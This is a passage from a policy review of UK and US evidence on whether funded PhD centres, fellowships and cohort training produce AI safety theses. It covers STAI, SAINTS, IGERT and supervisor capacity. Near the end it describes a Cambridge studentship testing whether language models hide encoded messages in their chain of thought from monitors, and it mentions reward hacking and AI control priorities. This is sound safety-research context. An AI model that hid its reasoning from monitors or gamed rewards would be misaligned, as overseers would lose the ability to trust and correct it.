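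In computer science, the closest evidence is about coauthorship. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, followed 3,401 people who were still publishing at least five years after the PhD. About 57% had stopped writing with their advisors almost at once, 34% stopped gradually and 9% carried on. Those who stopped almost at once had an average h-index of 24 (24 papers with at least 24 citations each) and about 2,300 citations, compared with 20 and about 1,600 for those who carried on.

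That does not show that leaving the advisor's topic helps. A computer scientist can stop writing with an advisor and keep working on the same problem. The people who stopped at once were also different beforehand. They had written 49% of their PhD papers with the advisor, compared with 69% for those who carried on.

Some of these conflicts may arise because the effect of moving away from a mentor's topics depends on how far the scientist moves. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, analysed about half a million mentorship records in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They sorted each pair's papers into topics according to which papers later authors cited together. Scientists who moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics had more impact than those who stayed on those topics or left them entirely. If that is right, researchers who compare small distances with moderate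 ones will find that distance helps, while those who compare moderate distances with large ones will find that it hurts.

Timing could also matter, because a new topic may take more than ten years to show benefits. Patsali and colleagues looked at the first five years after the PhD and Ding and colleagues at the first ten years of independence, whereas Ma and colleagues and Xing and colleagues followed careers for much longer.

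A PhD advisor's topic does not have to determine the topic of a researcher's whole career. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that the mentor in the first research job after the PhD mattered more to their success than the PhD advisor did. Trainees who combined ideas from both mentors did especially well. Someone with a PhD in machine learning could therefore move into AI safety afterwards and still use that training.

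### Do students with their own money choose differently?

A student with a portable fellowship can approach advisors who have run out of money, so she should have more advisors to choose from. It is much less clear whether fellows use this freedom to study different things. Alex's story fits the theory, but it is one case. Comparing the theses of fellows and research assistants would not settle the question either, because fellowships are selective and the winners may have had firmer ideas to begin with. NSF gave fellowships to only about 15% of applicants in 2020, according to *Government funding of research beyond biomedicine*. A fellow is also limited to the advisors who exist and have time. Of Brianna's four astrophysicists, the one who had just taken a student might well have refused her even if she had brought her own funding.

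The freedom of a fellowship may also make students less likely to go into research jobs. According to *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*, Blume-Kohout and Adhikari found that biomedical PhDs supported mainly as research assistants were 4.6 to 11 percentage points more likely to take a research job than those on fellowships. One explanation is that an assistant's work contributes directly to the advisor's own papers, which gives the advisor more reason to train and manage that student. Another is that the two groups wanted different careers from the start.

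If the first explanation is right, a portable fellowship in AI safety would help students work with a safety advisor, but the advisor might give them less attention. Adding some research money for the advisor would be a fairly cheap way to guard against that.

### Advisors have less influence over careers

Advisors mostly seem to want their students to become academics. Sauermann and Roach (2012), in *Science PhD Career Preferences*, surveyed 4,109 PhD students in the life sciences, chemistry and physics at 39 US universities. Students reported that their labs and departments encouraged faculty research careers far more strongly than any other career, even in chemistry, where jobs in industry are common.

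Many students did not share the career preferences they attributed to their advisors. Among chemistry PhD students, 45% of those early in the program and 32% of those near the end ranked a faculty research career as their most attractive option, alone or tied. The drop was about 7 percentage points in physics and the life sciences. *The Changing Landscape of Doctoral Education in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics* reports a later survey of STEM students in which 79% thought their advisor would rank a research career highest for them, but only 34% ranked it highest themselves.

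Sauermann and Roach did not survey computing students, who can often earn far more outside universities. If advisors in chemistry cannot persuade their students to pursue academic careers, advisors in AI will probably find it harder. A funder that chooses the right advisor may get a thesis on safety, but should not expect the advisor to keep the graduate in the field.

### How many students could safety supervisors take?

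A funder can designate a PhD place for AI safety, but the student still needs a supervisor who works on it. If nobody in the department does, the supervisor may relabel a familiar project as safety. The student could insist on a real safety topic, but would then have less expert help and fewer useful introductions. The supervisor could also move into safety, but getting them to do so would be expensive if established AI researchers are like the medical scientists Myers studied.

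Some supervisors may be more willing to take on a new topic. *Research independence* notes that advisors who want to start a new line of research sometimes encourage a student to explore it for them. A machine-learning professor curious about safety might do this, and it would cost the professor little if the student came with funding. The student bears most of the risk. A second supervisor who knows the subject would reduce it, and *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) found that PhD students in mathematics and related fields generally benefited from having more than one supervisor. The French student who wrote about marine growth had a co-supervisor whose research closely matched the thesis.

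How many suitable supervisors a country has depends on whom one counts. A professor who has published one paper on training models from human feedback might qualify on a generous definition of alignment research, and a strict one might admit only people who have worked on little else for years. Whatever the count, the number of students they can take is simple to work out:

new students per year = supervisors × free places per supervisor ÷ length of the PhD in years

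The table gives the result for a four-year PhD, using invented numbers of supervisors.

| Suitable supervisors | One free place each | Three free places each | Five free places each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 a year | 30 a year | 50 a year |
| 100 | 25 a year | 75 a year | 125 a year |
| 200 | 50 a year | 150 a year | 250 a year |

A government that funded 100 new AI safety PhD students a year, each for four years, would have 400 at any one time. They would need 80 supervisors with room for five students each, or 400 with room for one. If the students took 5.7 years, the US median, there would be about 570 at a time.

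If an alignment professor already has as many students as they can supervise, a student funded to work on safety would displace another who would probably have worked on alignment too. The funder would then pay for a safety thesis without increasing the number written. Extra places add most when supervisors have time for more students but no money to fund them, like the astrophysicists who turned Brianna away.

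Training more supervisors takes a long time. Forty supervisors with five places each would take 50 students a year. If one graduate in ten later supervised safety PhDs, the field would gain five supervisors a year and take eight years to double. Those eight years would begin only when the first graduates were ready to supervise, perhaps eight to ten years after starting their own PhDs. Hiring established researchers from companies or other countries would be faster, although recruiting them from another university adds little to the world's supply.

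## What does training students in cohorts add?

A government that wants more AI safety theses needs both students and supervisors who work on safety. A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) recruits them together, with about ten students a year for five years and a list of supervisors who have signed up to its theme. Several studies have asked students whether they like being trained in a cohort, but hardly any have checked whether it changes their thesis topics.

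### From the bid to the thesis

When EPSRC calls for bids, it limits the themes of doctoral centres. In its 2023 round, it required every bid to address at least one of seven priorities, such as quantum technologies or health, and left universities to propose the subject. It kept bids on the mathematical and computational foundations of AI in this round and sent bids on AI's applications and implications to a separate UKRI competition (EPSRC, 2023). A centre on AI alignment could plausibly have fitted either competition.

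The wording of the winning bid largely determines how much choice students have over their thesis topics. A centre for "trustworthy AI" could accept almost any machine-learning thesis, while a centre for detecting deception in language models would have to reject many proposals. Universities have some reason to choose the broader wording, because they must persuade reviewers that the subject can occupy 50 students and will still matter when the last of them graduates.

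The competition takes more than a year. EPSRC opened the 2023 round in November 2022 and announced the winners in March 2024. EPSRC (2022) scheduled a first cut in May, then expert review and interviews in the autumn. It also planned to balance its portfolio at both stages, so a strong bid could presumably lose because another covered similar ground. After the first cut, EPSRC (2023) told universities that it had received many more good outlines than it could take further.

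Each centre needs roughly 20 to 40 supervisors with strong records. Once four cohorts have arrived, it has about 40 students, or one or two per supervisor. Suppose a centre for AI safety lists 30 supervisors, but only 10 do safety research. For every student to work on safety, those 10 would have to take four each. More likely, some students would go to the other 20 supervisors and work on whatever those supervisors already study. A centre in a small field will probably have a list like this, because it has to find at least 20 established supervisors.

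Supervisors have good reason to join anyway. *Centres for Doctoral Training*, a set of EPSRC slides by Fleming, reports that the 2013 centres had no shortage of projects or supervisors when they opened, but had difficulty managing the expectations of academics who wanted students. Such academics have an obvious reason to relabel familiar projects.

Students usually begin with taught courses, and some try two short research projects, possibly in a company, before turning one into a PhD, as Physics World's *'Dismay' as cuts hit major UK PhD training programme* describes. EPSRC requires assessed courses but does not specify their content. Courses on safety would give students a common vocabulary and common methods, but a student could pass them all and still write a thesis on another topic.

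Trial projects probably do more to keep students on the theme, because the centre can limit the projects to that theme. They also let students see how a supervisor treats people before committing to work with that supervisor for several years. That might have helped the physics students who gave up topics they loved to get away from particular advisors.

Once the main project begins, the supervisor has most of the influence. EPSRC noted in its 2021 review that centre directors tend to be more involved in students' training than the people who manage its block grants. Each centre also has an advisory board, and universities report details of every student's project to EPSRC. But PhD students don't have to deliver results promised in advance, as researchers on a grant do, and EPSRC counts this freedom among the strengths of doctoral research. A student whose safety project fails in the second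 year can turn it into a different project, and probably should if they couldn't otherwise complete a thesis.

Outside partners can keep students on the centre's theme or draw them away from it. EPSRC pays for the equivalent of 40 of the 50 students, and the centre has to raise cash for the rest from its universities, companies or other bodies. Partners can pay for a whole studentship, help design the project, supervise it and host placements. A company that needs to know whether its model is safe to release might hold a student to the theme more firmly than an academic would, but one that mainly wants a cheaper model would not.

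This dependence could be greater in AI than in other fields, because AI experiments can need a lot of computing and the 2023 grants could not be spent on any single item of equipment worth more than £10,000.

Partners may also hire students before they finish. EPSRC's 2021 review found that students in CDTs and on company-led studentships were marginally less likely than others to submit a thesis. The review gives an anecdotal explanation, that these students had accepted job offers from partners.

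### How the programme grew and shrank

EPSRC has funded doctoral centres since 1992, starting with engineering, and launched the present programme in 2009 with 59 centres. The second round, in 2013, grew partly for political reasons. Fleming reports that EPSRC received 356 outlines and expected to fund 75 to 80 centres. Ministers then found more money, including enough for 22 centres that the Chancellor announced in the 2014 Budget, and the total reached 115.

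In the 2018 round, EPSRC funded only 75 centres from its ordinary budget. Physics World counted 80 of the 115 existing centres as losing their funding and 35 as keeping it, although EPSRC said about 40 of the new centres built on earlier ones.

Past performance seems to have made little difference to which centres EPSRC renewed. It had scored every centre from 1 to 4 in 2017, and it renewed only 16 of the 44 with the top score. It also renewed a quantum technology centre at University College London that was among the 19 with the bottom score. One interview panel member said she had not known about the scores, according to Times Higher Education's *UK research council 'misleading' on quality of doctoral training* (2018). EPSRC told Physics World that it had judged new and existing centres by the same criteria to give new subjects a fair chance.

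This policy makes it easier to start a centre on a new subject such as AI safety, but harder to keep one going. A centre may spend five years building courses, finding partners and persuading supervisors to take up the subject, and then have no more students for those partners and supervisors.

The 2023 round supports 65 centres and more than 4,000 students, about 5% fewer students than in 2018 because each student costs more. EPSRC is contributing £479 million and universities £169 million, while companies, charities and public bodies have promised £420 million in money and other support. The AI safety centres belong to UKRI's separate AI programme, and none of these 65 has AI safety in its title.

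### What the UK evaluations compared

*Research intelligence* (Howgego and Jump, 2012) reports that an independent review in 2011 found most of the first centres were making good progress or better. The reviewers called the centres an effective way to train a cohort and praised the industrial money they attracted. The review assessed how well centres were running, and the main findings that Fleming lists from it don't mention students' thesis topics. Alison Rodger, who directed a centre at Warwick, had tried to collect evidence that CDTs worked better than ordinary PhDs, but gave up because she could not work out who the control group should be.

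EPSRC's 2021 review drew on workshops with academics, companies and students, and on EPSRC and national records. It found that 72% of EPSRC-funded graduates went into careers in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 51% of all graduates in the same subjects. But only about 45% of EPSRC's students were in cohort-based Centres for Doctoral Training, and the review did not report their careers separately. The gap could therefore be due to the funding, the universities or the students themselves rather than to cohort training.

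The same review came closer than any other UK evaluation to measuring which topics students work on. EPSRC assigns each student's project to a research area, and it had decided which areas should grow, shrink or stay the same. Student numbers followed the plan in every area except AI, which grew more than planned because of extra targeted funding.

So the council's priorities seem to affect what students research. But research grants shifted in the same way at the same time, and EPSRC did not separate CDT students from other students. The categories are also too broad to show what happened within AI.

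RAND Europe, a research institute, contributed focus groups and a review of the literature on doctorates in engineering and the physical sciences, *EPSRC review of doctoral education* (Stevenson, d'Angelo and colleagues, 2021). *Exploring the value of engineering and physical sciences doctorates* summarises both. Students were generally positive about their supervision and training, and thought a closer relationship with EPSRC would help to build a doctoral community. The work was about skills and careers, and did not compare cohort students with others or look at whether their topics had changed.

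Evidence from social science is less favourable. The Economic and Social Research Council copied EPSRC's model in 2011 and funded 21 centres. For *The DTC Effect* (2018), Budd, O'Connell and colleagues interviewed 30 staff and 30 students at universities inside and outside the scheme, and used national data on doctoral students. They found that funded students knew little about what their centre was for, and that the centre seemed to add little to their experience. Students who had a community had almost always organised it themselves.

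Unlike a typical CDT, these centres covered the social sciences broadly, and some spread their students across as many as ten universities, so two members of a "cohort" might have shared neither a subject nor a building. Ten people working on AI safety in one place would have more to talk about. The study suggests that shared funding is not enough to create a cohort.

*Support, belonging and access* (McGee, 2023) surveyed 209 students in centres and partnerships run by several research councils, and interviewed 11 staff. Students named shared learning, friendship and peer support among the advantages of a cohort, and competition among the disadvantages. McGee had managed a CDT herself and discusses how that might have affected the research. Like the social science study, this one examined students' experience and access to funding, and did not examine the choice of thesis topic as an outcome.

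### American programmes with comparison groups

The US evidence is better. In 1998 NSF began the Integrative Graduate Education and Research Traineeship (IGERT), which gave universities grants to train PhD students across disciplines. Like CDT students, IGERT trainees took extra courses and worked with people outside their own research group, but they stayed in ordinary departments and also met those departments' requirements.

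Evaluators at the consultancy Abt Associates asked the heads of IGERT departments which other departments they competed with for students, then surveyed students in both groups of departments. IGERT students reported more contact with other disciplines, with no loss of depth in their own. They were also twice as likely to have had formal training in research ethics.

IGERT seems to have affected supervisors too. About half of the academics involved reported benefits such as learning new techniques or exploring research that would otherwise have gone unfunded. This is encouraging for AI safety, which needs more supervisors, although the academics who joined IGERT were presumably already interested in working across disciplines.

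A second Abt study, *Bridging Disciplinary Divides* (Carney and Neishi, 2010), compared IGERT graduates with graduates of similarly good departments that had no IGERT programme, matching the two groups on citizenship and year of graduation.

| | IGERT graduates | Comparison graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in interdisciplinary study when applying | 85% | 75% |
| Thesis drew on at least two disciplines | 75% | 61% |
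| Average time to PhD | 5.63 years | 6.04 years |
| Research is the main part of their job | 75% | 63% |
| Work on projects that combine disciplines | 84% | 73% |

Of the results in these evaluations, the one in the second row comes closest to showing that a cohort programme changed students' theses. But the two groups already differed by 10 percentage points in their interest in such work when they applied, and their theses differed by only 14 points, so much of the difference could be due to who joined. Carney and Neishi acknowledge this problem and call their findings exploratory. The comparison group also had a lower response rate (52% against 66%).

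Even if the programme caused the difference, the cohort may not have been responsible. IGERT paid students directly, without tying them to an advisor's grant or to teaching. One graduate said the money had let them take on a difficult topic that was new to their advisor's laboratory. A portable fellowship might have let them do the same.

The two groups went into similar kinds of jobs, so the training did not obviously push people towards universities or companies. All the IGERT graduates still used some of the disciplines from their theses, but 43% were working in new fields one to eight years after the PhD. That is a success for a programme meant to produce flexible researchers, but less welcome to a funder trying to build up one field. Without a figure for the comparison group, it is impossible to tell whether IGERT made people more likely to move.

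"Interdisciplinary" also describes how people work more than what they work on. An alignment thesis could stay entirely within computer science, and a thesis combining neuroscience with computer science could be pure capabilities research. Applying the IGERT result to AI safety assumes that a programme that can encourage students to combine disciplines can also keep them on a particular problem.

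IGERT's successor, the NSF Research Traineeship, funds themed groups such as the one on ethical AI at the University of Texas at Austin. The traineeship does not appear to have had a similar programme-wide evaluation. *Education and Evaluation for the NRT* is a case study of one site, whose staff wanted a modest data-collection plan they could keep up. They had noticed that programmes often start with ambitious plans and then collect less and less.

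### Would the same students have done as well anyway?

Cohorts could be particularly useful in AI safety because a lone safety student in a machine-learning department may have nobody to discuss the subject with. Ten students who have taken the same courses can read each other's drafts and share methods. A named centre also makes the field visible to applicants and employers. Among the IGERT graduates, 52% said that networking through the programme had helped them find a job, and 12% said they would not have enrolled at their university without it. In the earlier survey, Abt Associates found that about 20% of students might not have gone to graduate school at all. These are guesses by people who had benefited from the money, so the true figures may be lower.

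Peers can also lead each other away from a subject. If eight members of a ten-person safety cohort return from company internships excited about capabilities research, the other two will hear a lot about it. None of the evaluations tested for this effect.

Selection may also explain much of the success of cohort programmes. A systems engineering centre run by Bristol and Bath typically received 500 applications for 10 places, and the students it admitted would probably have done well elsewhere.

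The Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research, partly addressed this problem in the 1990s. It had funded a four-year neuroscience programme at University College London, similar in many ways to a CDT. Howgego and Jump report that the trust compared students who accepted a place with those who turned one down for an ordinary PhD. Nine years after starting, those who had accepted had published twice as many papers.

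Both groups had been good enough to get an offer, which makes this a much fairer comparison than one with PhD students in general. But the reasons some people turned the place down may also have affected how much they published. The programme also lasted a year longer than the three-year PhDs it was compared with, and that alone could have led to more papers. The result is about how much students published, so it doesn't show whether the programme changed what they worked on.

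### What else the money could buy

Adrian Sutton, who chaired a centre at Imperial College London, said the CDT approach cost 60% more than a traditional PhD. At that cost, the money for 100 traditional places would pay for about 62 CDT places. EPSRC's accounts suggest a smaller difference. In its 2021 review, CDTs had about 45% of both its students and its doctoral spending, so a CDT student cost EPSRC roughly the same per year as its other students.

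The two figures don't really conflict, because EPSRC's spending excludes what universities and partners contribute, and CDT students receive four years of funding, compared with an average of just over three and a half on block grants. A cohort may be quite cheap for a funder whose partners pay a large share, but it will cost more for one that wants to limit companies' involvement in safety research.

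Centres also concentrate students in fewer places. When the social science centres opened, the number of universities that could offer the council's PhD funding roughly halved, from 86. Bristol and University College London each lead seven centres from EPSRC's 2023 round. Concentration may suit AI safety at first, since a cohort needs several safety supervisors close together and few universities have them. But it doesn't help a safety researcher elsewhere who has time to supervise a student and no money to pay one.

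Another drawback is that a centre's theme lasts long enough that it may become outdated. Some centres from the 2023 round take their first students in 2025, so their last will finish around 2033, and safety research could change a great deal by then. A broader theme would be less likely to become outdated, but it would also let more students move away from safety.

Tony Barrett, a chemist at Imperial who campaigned against EPSRC's policies, objected to the council setting themes at all and compared it to East Germany. He complained that CDTs had displaced the project studentships academics used to explore new ideas. A government that funds safety PhDs is trying to steer research, so it is unlikely to object to steering in principle. But it should still worry about losing unplanned work, because useful ideas about safety may come from people no centre would have recruited.

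Some benefits of a cohort don't require a doctoral training centre. The UK's Council for the Mathematical Sciences told a House of Lords committee that mathematicians generally saw shared centres for taught courses as more sustainable than doctoral training centres when money was short (CMS, 2016). EPSRC also lets PhD students on other funding join a CDT's activities if this adds nothing to the cost of the grant. A safety centre could open its courses and seminars to machine-learning students across the country. It would not control their thesis topics, but a few might choose to work on safety, and they would already have supervisors and funding.

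## What have publicly funded AI safety PhD programmes done so far?

The UK government has funded two doctoral centres devoted to AI safety. The Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI), at King's College London and Imperial College London, took its first students in 2019. SAINTS, at the University of York, followed in 2024. STAI's founders built it around a family of methods for making AI systems easier to check, whereas York's team built SAINTS around the problem of keeping AI systems safe as they and their surroundings change after deployment.

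### Safe and Trusted AI

STAI specialises in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and statements that a person can read, whereas a language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers. According to STAI CDT's *PhD programme*, researchers can verify an explicit model and guarantee that solutions based on it are safe and correct. Suppose a hospital robot has a written rule never to enter a room where oxygen is in use. A program can check each of the robot's plans against that rule before the robot moves. It is much harder to check behaviour that a neural network has learned from examples.

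King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* explained the need for the centre by citing self-driving vehicles and image recognition as areas where AI might already be unsafe. The centre counts a system as safe if someone can give some assurance that it behaves correctly, a broad definition that much ordinary work on reliable software would meet.

UKRI paid for five yearly intakes at the STAI CDT. Meroño Peñuela (2021) advertised about 12 four-year places for 2022, and the centre took 14 students that year and 20 the next. The earlier intakes were smaller, so the centre has trained roughly 60 students with its own funding. Companies committed more than £1 million, according to the STAI CDT. Stipends and fees for 60 students would cost about £6.5 million at the UK minimum rates for 2026-27, so most of the money was probably public.

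The supervisors came from subjects in which King's and Imperial were already strong, such as logic, automated planning and computational argumentation (programs that weigh reasons for and against a claim). This made it easy to find enough supervisors. But because the theme suited their existing work, nobody can now tell how many of the same theses they would have supervised without the centre.

Students reached their topics in different ways. STAI CDT's *Mackenzie Jorgensen* describes a student who joined largely for an advertised project on discrimination by AI systems and its supervisors. In STAI CDT's *Francis Rhys Ward*, another student praises his supervisors for letting him follow his own technical interests.

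STAI's first cohort did a group project with Royal Mail, one of the programme's partners. At a three-day workshop in 2026, one team proposed a way to reduce the risks of compressing AI applications to run on phones, since compression can weaken their safeguards. The STAI CDT reported that the judges included someone from Ofcom, the communications regulator.

### What STAI students work on

The centre's news pages list the titles of three finished theses. Two of them are Patrick Henriksen's "Robust Neural Networks: Verification, Training, and Repair" and Mackenzie Jorgensen's "Mitigating Negative Impacts from Socio-Technical AI". Both are safety research, though neither is about alignment.

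The third is harder to classify. Avinash Kori's STAI CDT profile describes a project on explaining the decisions of image-recognition networks, but his thesis was called "Towards Human like Visual Reasoning: Theory and Applications of Object-centric Learning". Object-centric models represent a scene as separate objects, which may make their decisions easier to explain but may also simply make them better at visual tasks.

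Three theses are too few to characterise a centre, but its website also has short project descriptions for 56 current and former students. The table sorts the projects by the aim stated in the opening lines of each description. A project counts as alignment if the aim is to make AI systems act on people's values or intentions, or to stop them exploiting loopholes in their goals. It counts as other safety if the aim is to make systems less harmful, fairer, more reliable, or easier to check or explain. All other projects count as general AI, including those with descriptions too vague to show an aim.

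| When the students joined | Alignment | Other safety | General AI | Names language models or generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 or soon after | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Most recent | 1 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| **All** | **5** | **37** | **14** | **8** |

Three quarters of the projects have some safety aim, but only 5 of the 56 are about alignment, and none of those 5 mentions language models. According to the STAI CDT, two students in the first intake worked on how artificial agents could reason about human values or cope with people who hold those values inconsistently. A third studied safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without doing anything dangerous. A fourth aimed to make recommender systems and content moderation serve society better. The fifth project is more recent and uses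 mathematical logic to find the loopholes behind reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

The sorting is rough, and a stricter reader could classify several projects differently. Students wrote these descriptions for a safety centre's website, so they had a reason to mention safety. But the descriptions can also leave out safety work. Nandi Schoots's description is about AI inspired by psychology, so the table lists her project as general AI, yet in 2021 she presented a paper on the safety properties of a method that learns explicit rules from examples.

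The papers show more clearly what "other safety" means in practice. Alexander Goodall worked on shielding for reinforcement learning. A shield uses a model of the environment to predict what the system's next action will lead to, and intervenes if that action seems likely to break a safety rule. Benedikt Brückner worked on verification, which aims to prove that no small change to an input will change a neural network's answer. His method splits a problem that is too hard to solve at once into smaller ones.

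Other papers are further from what a frontier AI company would call safety research. One reports farm workers' views on fruit-picking robots, and another examines whether methods for reducing bias are legal. Both could prevent real harm. A paper on measuring the creativity of image generators is harder to defend as safety research of any kind.

### Did the topics move towards language models?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. None of the 29 project descriptions from the centre's first three intakes mentions language models or generative AI, but 7 of the 15 most recent do. So the centre's topics shifted, but mostly because new students arrived with different funding.

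After the fifth intake, the centre began to rely on "aligned" students. According to STAI CDT's *Apply Now*, these students benefit from the centre's activities but are not directly funded by it. Two of them work on a £3.5 million project on auditing AI for harm. STAI CDT's *Dr Elizabeth Black and Professor ELena Simperl are part of major project* (2024) traces the project's funding back to UKRI. The public was therefore still funding their work, but now through a research grant that set the subject.

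One of the two is designing language models that draft articles for Wikipedia editors, particularly in languages with few resources. According to STAI CDT's *Gerrit Quaremba*, the project should also let people audit the models. The thesis therefore combines capabilities research on improving article-writing with safety research on auditing.

Some students from the earlier intakes changed direction too. Shahin Honarvar joined in 2021 to work on testing machine-learning systems. By 2025 he was presenting a set of tests for language models that write code, according to the STAI CDT. Two robotics students from the same intake ran a 2024 workshop on language models as decision makers.

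A theme set before 2019 therefore did not stop students from taking up a technology that became important later, but it probably slowed them down, because the courses and most of the supervisors' expertise were about symbolic methods. Some recent students have combined the newer technology with symbolic methods. One student listed by the STAI CDT pairs a language model with a store of explicit facts, because the model writes fluently but inconsistently.

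Funders may do better to name a problem in the theme and leave the methods open. For example, "How can people tell when an AI system has made a mistake?" was a sensible question in 2018 and still is, but the best method for answering it has changed a lot.

King's applied for funding for a successor called Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI. UKRI (2023) included the bid on a shortlist of 32 in April 2023 and later funded 12 centres. STAI's later reliance on aligned students suggests that the bid failed. If so, the UK spent five years assembling safety supervisors and partners, then stopped paying for new cohorts just as governments were becoming much more interested in AI safety.

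### SAINTS

The York centre's subject is the "lifelong safety assurance of AI-enabled autonomous systems". Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough to use and setting it out so that others can check it. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and railways, but AI-enabled systems can also change their own behaviour by retraining themselves.

The SAINTS proposal gives the example of an AI service for cancer screening. Its developers would need to update it as medical knowledge advances and adapt it to how each region treats patients. Any update could make it less safe, or make it work worse for some groups of patients than for others. Staff who have seen it get a hundred scans right may also stop checking its results carefully. After changes like these, evidence collected before launch may no longer apply.

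Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* puts UKRI's spending on the 12 centres at £117 million, an average of just under £10 million each. SAINTS planned to train 60 researchers. In May 2025, further support from partners led to an extra recruitment round, open to computer scientists and sociologists (SAINTS CDT, 2025).

Like STAI, SAINTS grew out of existing work. The foundation and the university set up a programme on the safety of autonomous systems in 2018, and that programme's research director now runs the centre. The team named in the bid had 11 academics, all from York. Each would have to supervise about five students if nobody else joined, but the centre draws on several departments and can presumably recruit more supervisors.

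Applicants to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* do not need a supervisor or a research proposal at the first stage. The centre asks them to show how their interests fit one of its research themes, and those who get through attend a group selection event and an interview. The centre therefore checks their interest in safety before any supervisor can suggest a familiar project. For a funder worried about existing work being relabelled as safety research, this seems better than letting each supervisor advertise a topic.

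More than 30 companies, regulators, charities and government bodies support SAINTS and are closely involved in the students' research. One is NATS, which handles about 2.5 million flights a year through UK airspace and the North Atlantic. NATS explains in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* that it wants to use AI to help air traffic controllers and must be able to show that the AI parts of its systems are safe. A partner like this has a strong interest in keeping a student on the theme, but because it needs safe air traffic software, it has much less reason to care whether a general-purpose AI model would deceive its developers.

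SAINTS CDT covers an unusually wide mix of subjects. For example, it has advertised for someone to study what role the law should play in reducing harm from AI and sharing out its risks and benefits. Its first students began only in 2024, so it is too early to sort their theses as STAI's are sorted in the table.

### Where the graduates have gone

STAI does not appear to have published a full account of its graduates' jobs. The closest available source is STAI CDT (2026), which describes its 2026 retreat, where six graduates talked to current students about their careers. One had worked in a start-up, and another had won funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK public body that backs ambitious projects. The other four had taken postdoctoral posts, which are temporary research jobs for people with PhDs.

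One of the four, Richard Willis, had studied how incentives affect cooperation between artificial agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, is funding his postdoctoral project on how AI systems cooperate. This is what a government would hope for from a safety PhD. But a centre chooses whom to invite to a careers panel, and it may be less likely to invite someone who left safety research for a better-paid job.

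Publishing graduates' destinations is not difficult, and a centre in Edinburgh has done it for a predecessor that trained students in biomedical AI. AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations* shows 42% in industry, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare. Those percentages would fit a group of only 19 people, so they are weak evidence about AI graduates in general. A safety centre would also need to report what its graduates work on, because a job in industry could mean testing a model for dangerous behaviour or making it faster.

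### How much of the UK's doctoral training in AI is about safety?

By the strictest count, publicly funded AI safety PhD programmes have done very little so far. SAINTS is one of the 12 AI centres in the latest round (8%). If the other 11 and EPSRC's 65 other new centres each train about as many students as SAINTS, its 60 places are about 1% of the total.

Of the 32 proposals on UKRI's shortlist, only those from York and King's had "safe" or "safety" in their titles, but a looser count would add four others for making AI responsible, trustworthy or dependable. In one of these, a team at Edinburgh proposed to train more than 50 people to make language technology responsible, with partners including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of those students might do work closer to the risks of advanced language models than anyone at SAINTS, while others might work on improving chatbots.

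The government is mainly paying to train people who can apply AI. Most of the shortlist was about using AI in other fields, such as drug discovery, farming, music or offshore energy. AI Decisions CDT's *Cohort research projects* describes first-year work on fluid dynamics and the early universe at one of the new centres. Another new centre, the PrO-AI CDT, aims to train people to build AI applications for science and business.

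Safety students also study at centres with no safety theme. The University of Bristol's *Lucy Farnik* describes a doctoral student interested in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network are doing, though she says she expects her interests to change. Counting safety students by centre title misses people like her and includes STAI students whose projects have little to do with safety.

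### Single studentships and programmes abroad

A university can fund a single safety PhD without setting up a dedicated centre. Oxford offered a place starting in October 2026 on *Advancing Technical AI Governance and Safety* within the AIMS CDT, an EPSRC centre for autonomous machines. The centre's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship* lists possible research problems, such as how an outsider could audit an AI system without seeing private data, or how to verify the computation a developer used to train a model. A government would need a verification method like this to enforce limits on training.

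The Oxford student will have one supervisor from machine learning and another from the university's AI Governance Initiative, and will train alongside people working on robots and sensors. Adding a safety thesis this way is cheap because the centre already has courses and staff, but it depends on someone at the university wanting to supervise the topic.

A Cambridge studentship is closer still to the problems of frontier models, but its money comes from a private philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers would like to read this "chain of thought" to see what a model is doing, but it is useful only if the words mean what they appear to mean.

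The University of Cambridge's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety* (2026) describes two possible first projects. In one, the student has a model's reasoning paraphrased partway through and compares its final answers with those it gives without the paraphrasing. If the answers get worse, the exact wording affected them in a way that its plain meaning does not explain, and the student then looks for the cause, which could be a secret code. In the other, a person or a second model reads the reasoning and tries to predict the answer. More accurate predictions indicate more transparent reasoning, and the accuracy score can be used as a reward in training.

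These projects fill the first 18 months. The student, the supervisor and Coefficient Giving then decide together what comes next. UKRI has far less influence over a thesis at STAI or SAINTS. Coefficient Giving's involvement makes the research unlikely to drift away from safety, but it removes some of the freedom that EPSRC values in doctoral research.

Other private funders let applicants choose their topic. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 177 applications for fellowships on how AI systems and people can cooperate. Many students evidently want to work on at least one part of safety, although some applicants may already have been doing so and only wanted better funding.

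Governments elsewhere pay for related training. Germany supports a graduate school for reliable AI in Munich, and NSF supports the traineeship on responsible and ethical AI at the University of Texas at Austin. Students can fit about as many topics under "reliable" or "responsible" as under "safe and trusted", so the names alone do not show how much alignment research either programme produces.

### Paying for research projects instead

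The UK also funds alignment research directly. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched *The Alignment Project*, a £15 million fund, with partners that included UKRI, Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund offered most projects between £50,000 and £1 million. Its two priority questions were how to prevent an AI system from taking dangerous actions even when it attempts them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

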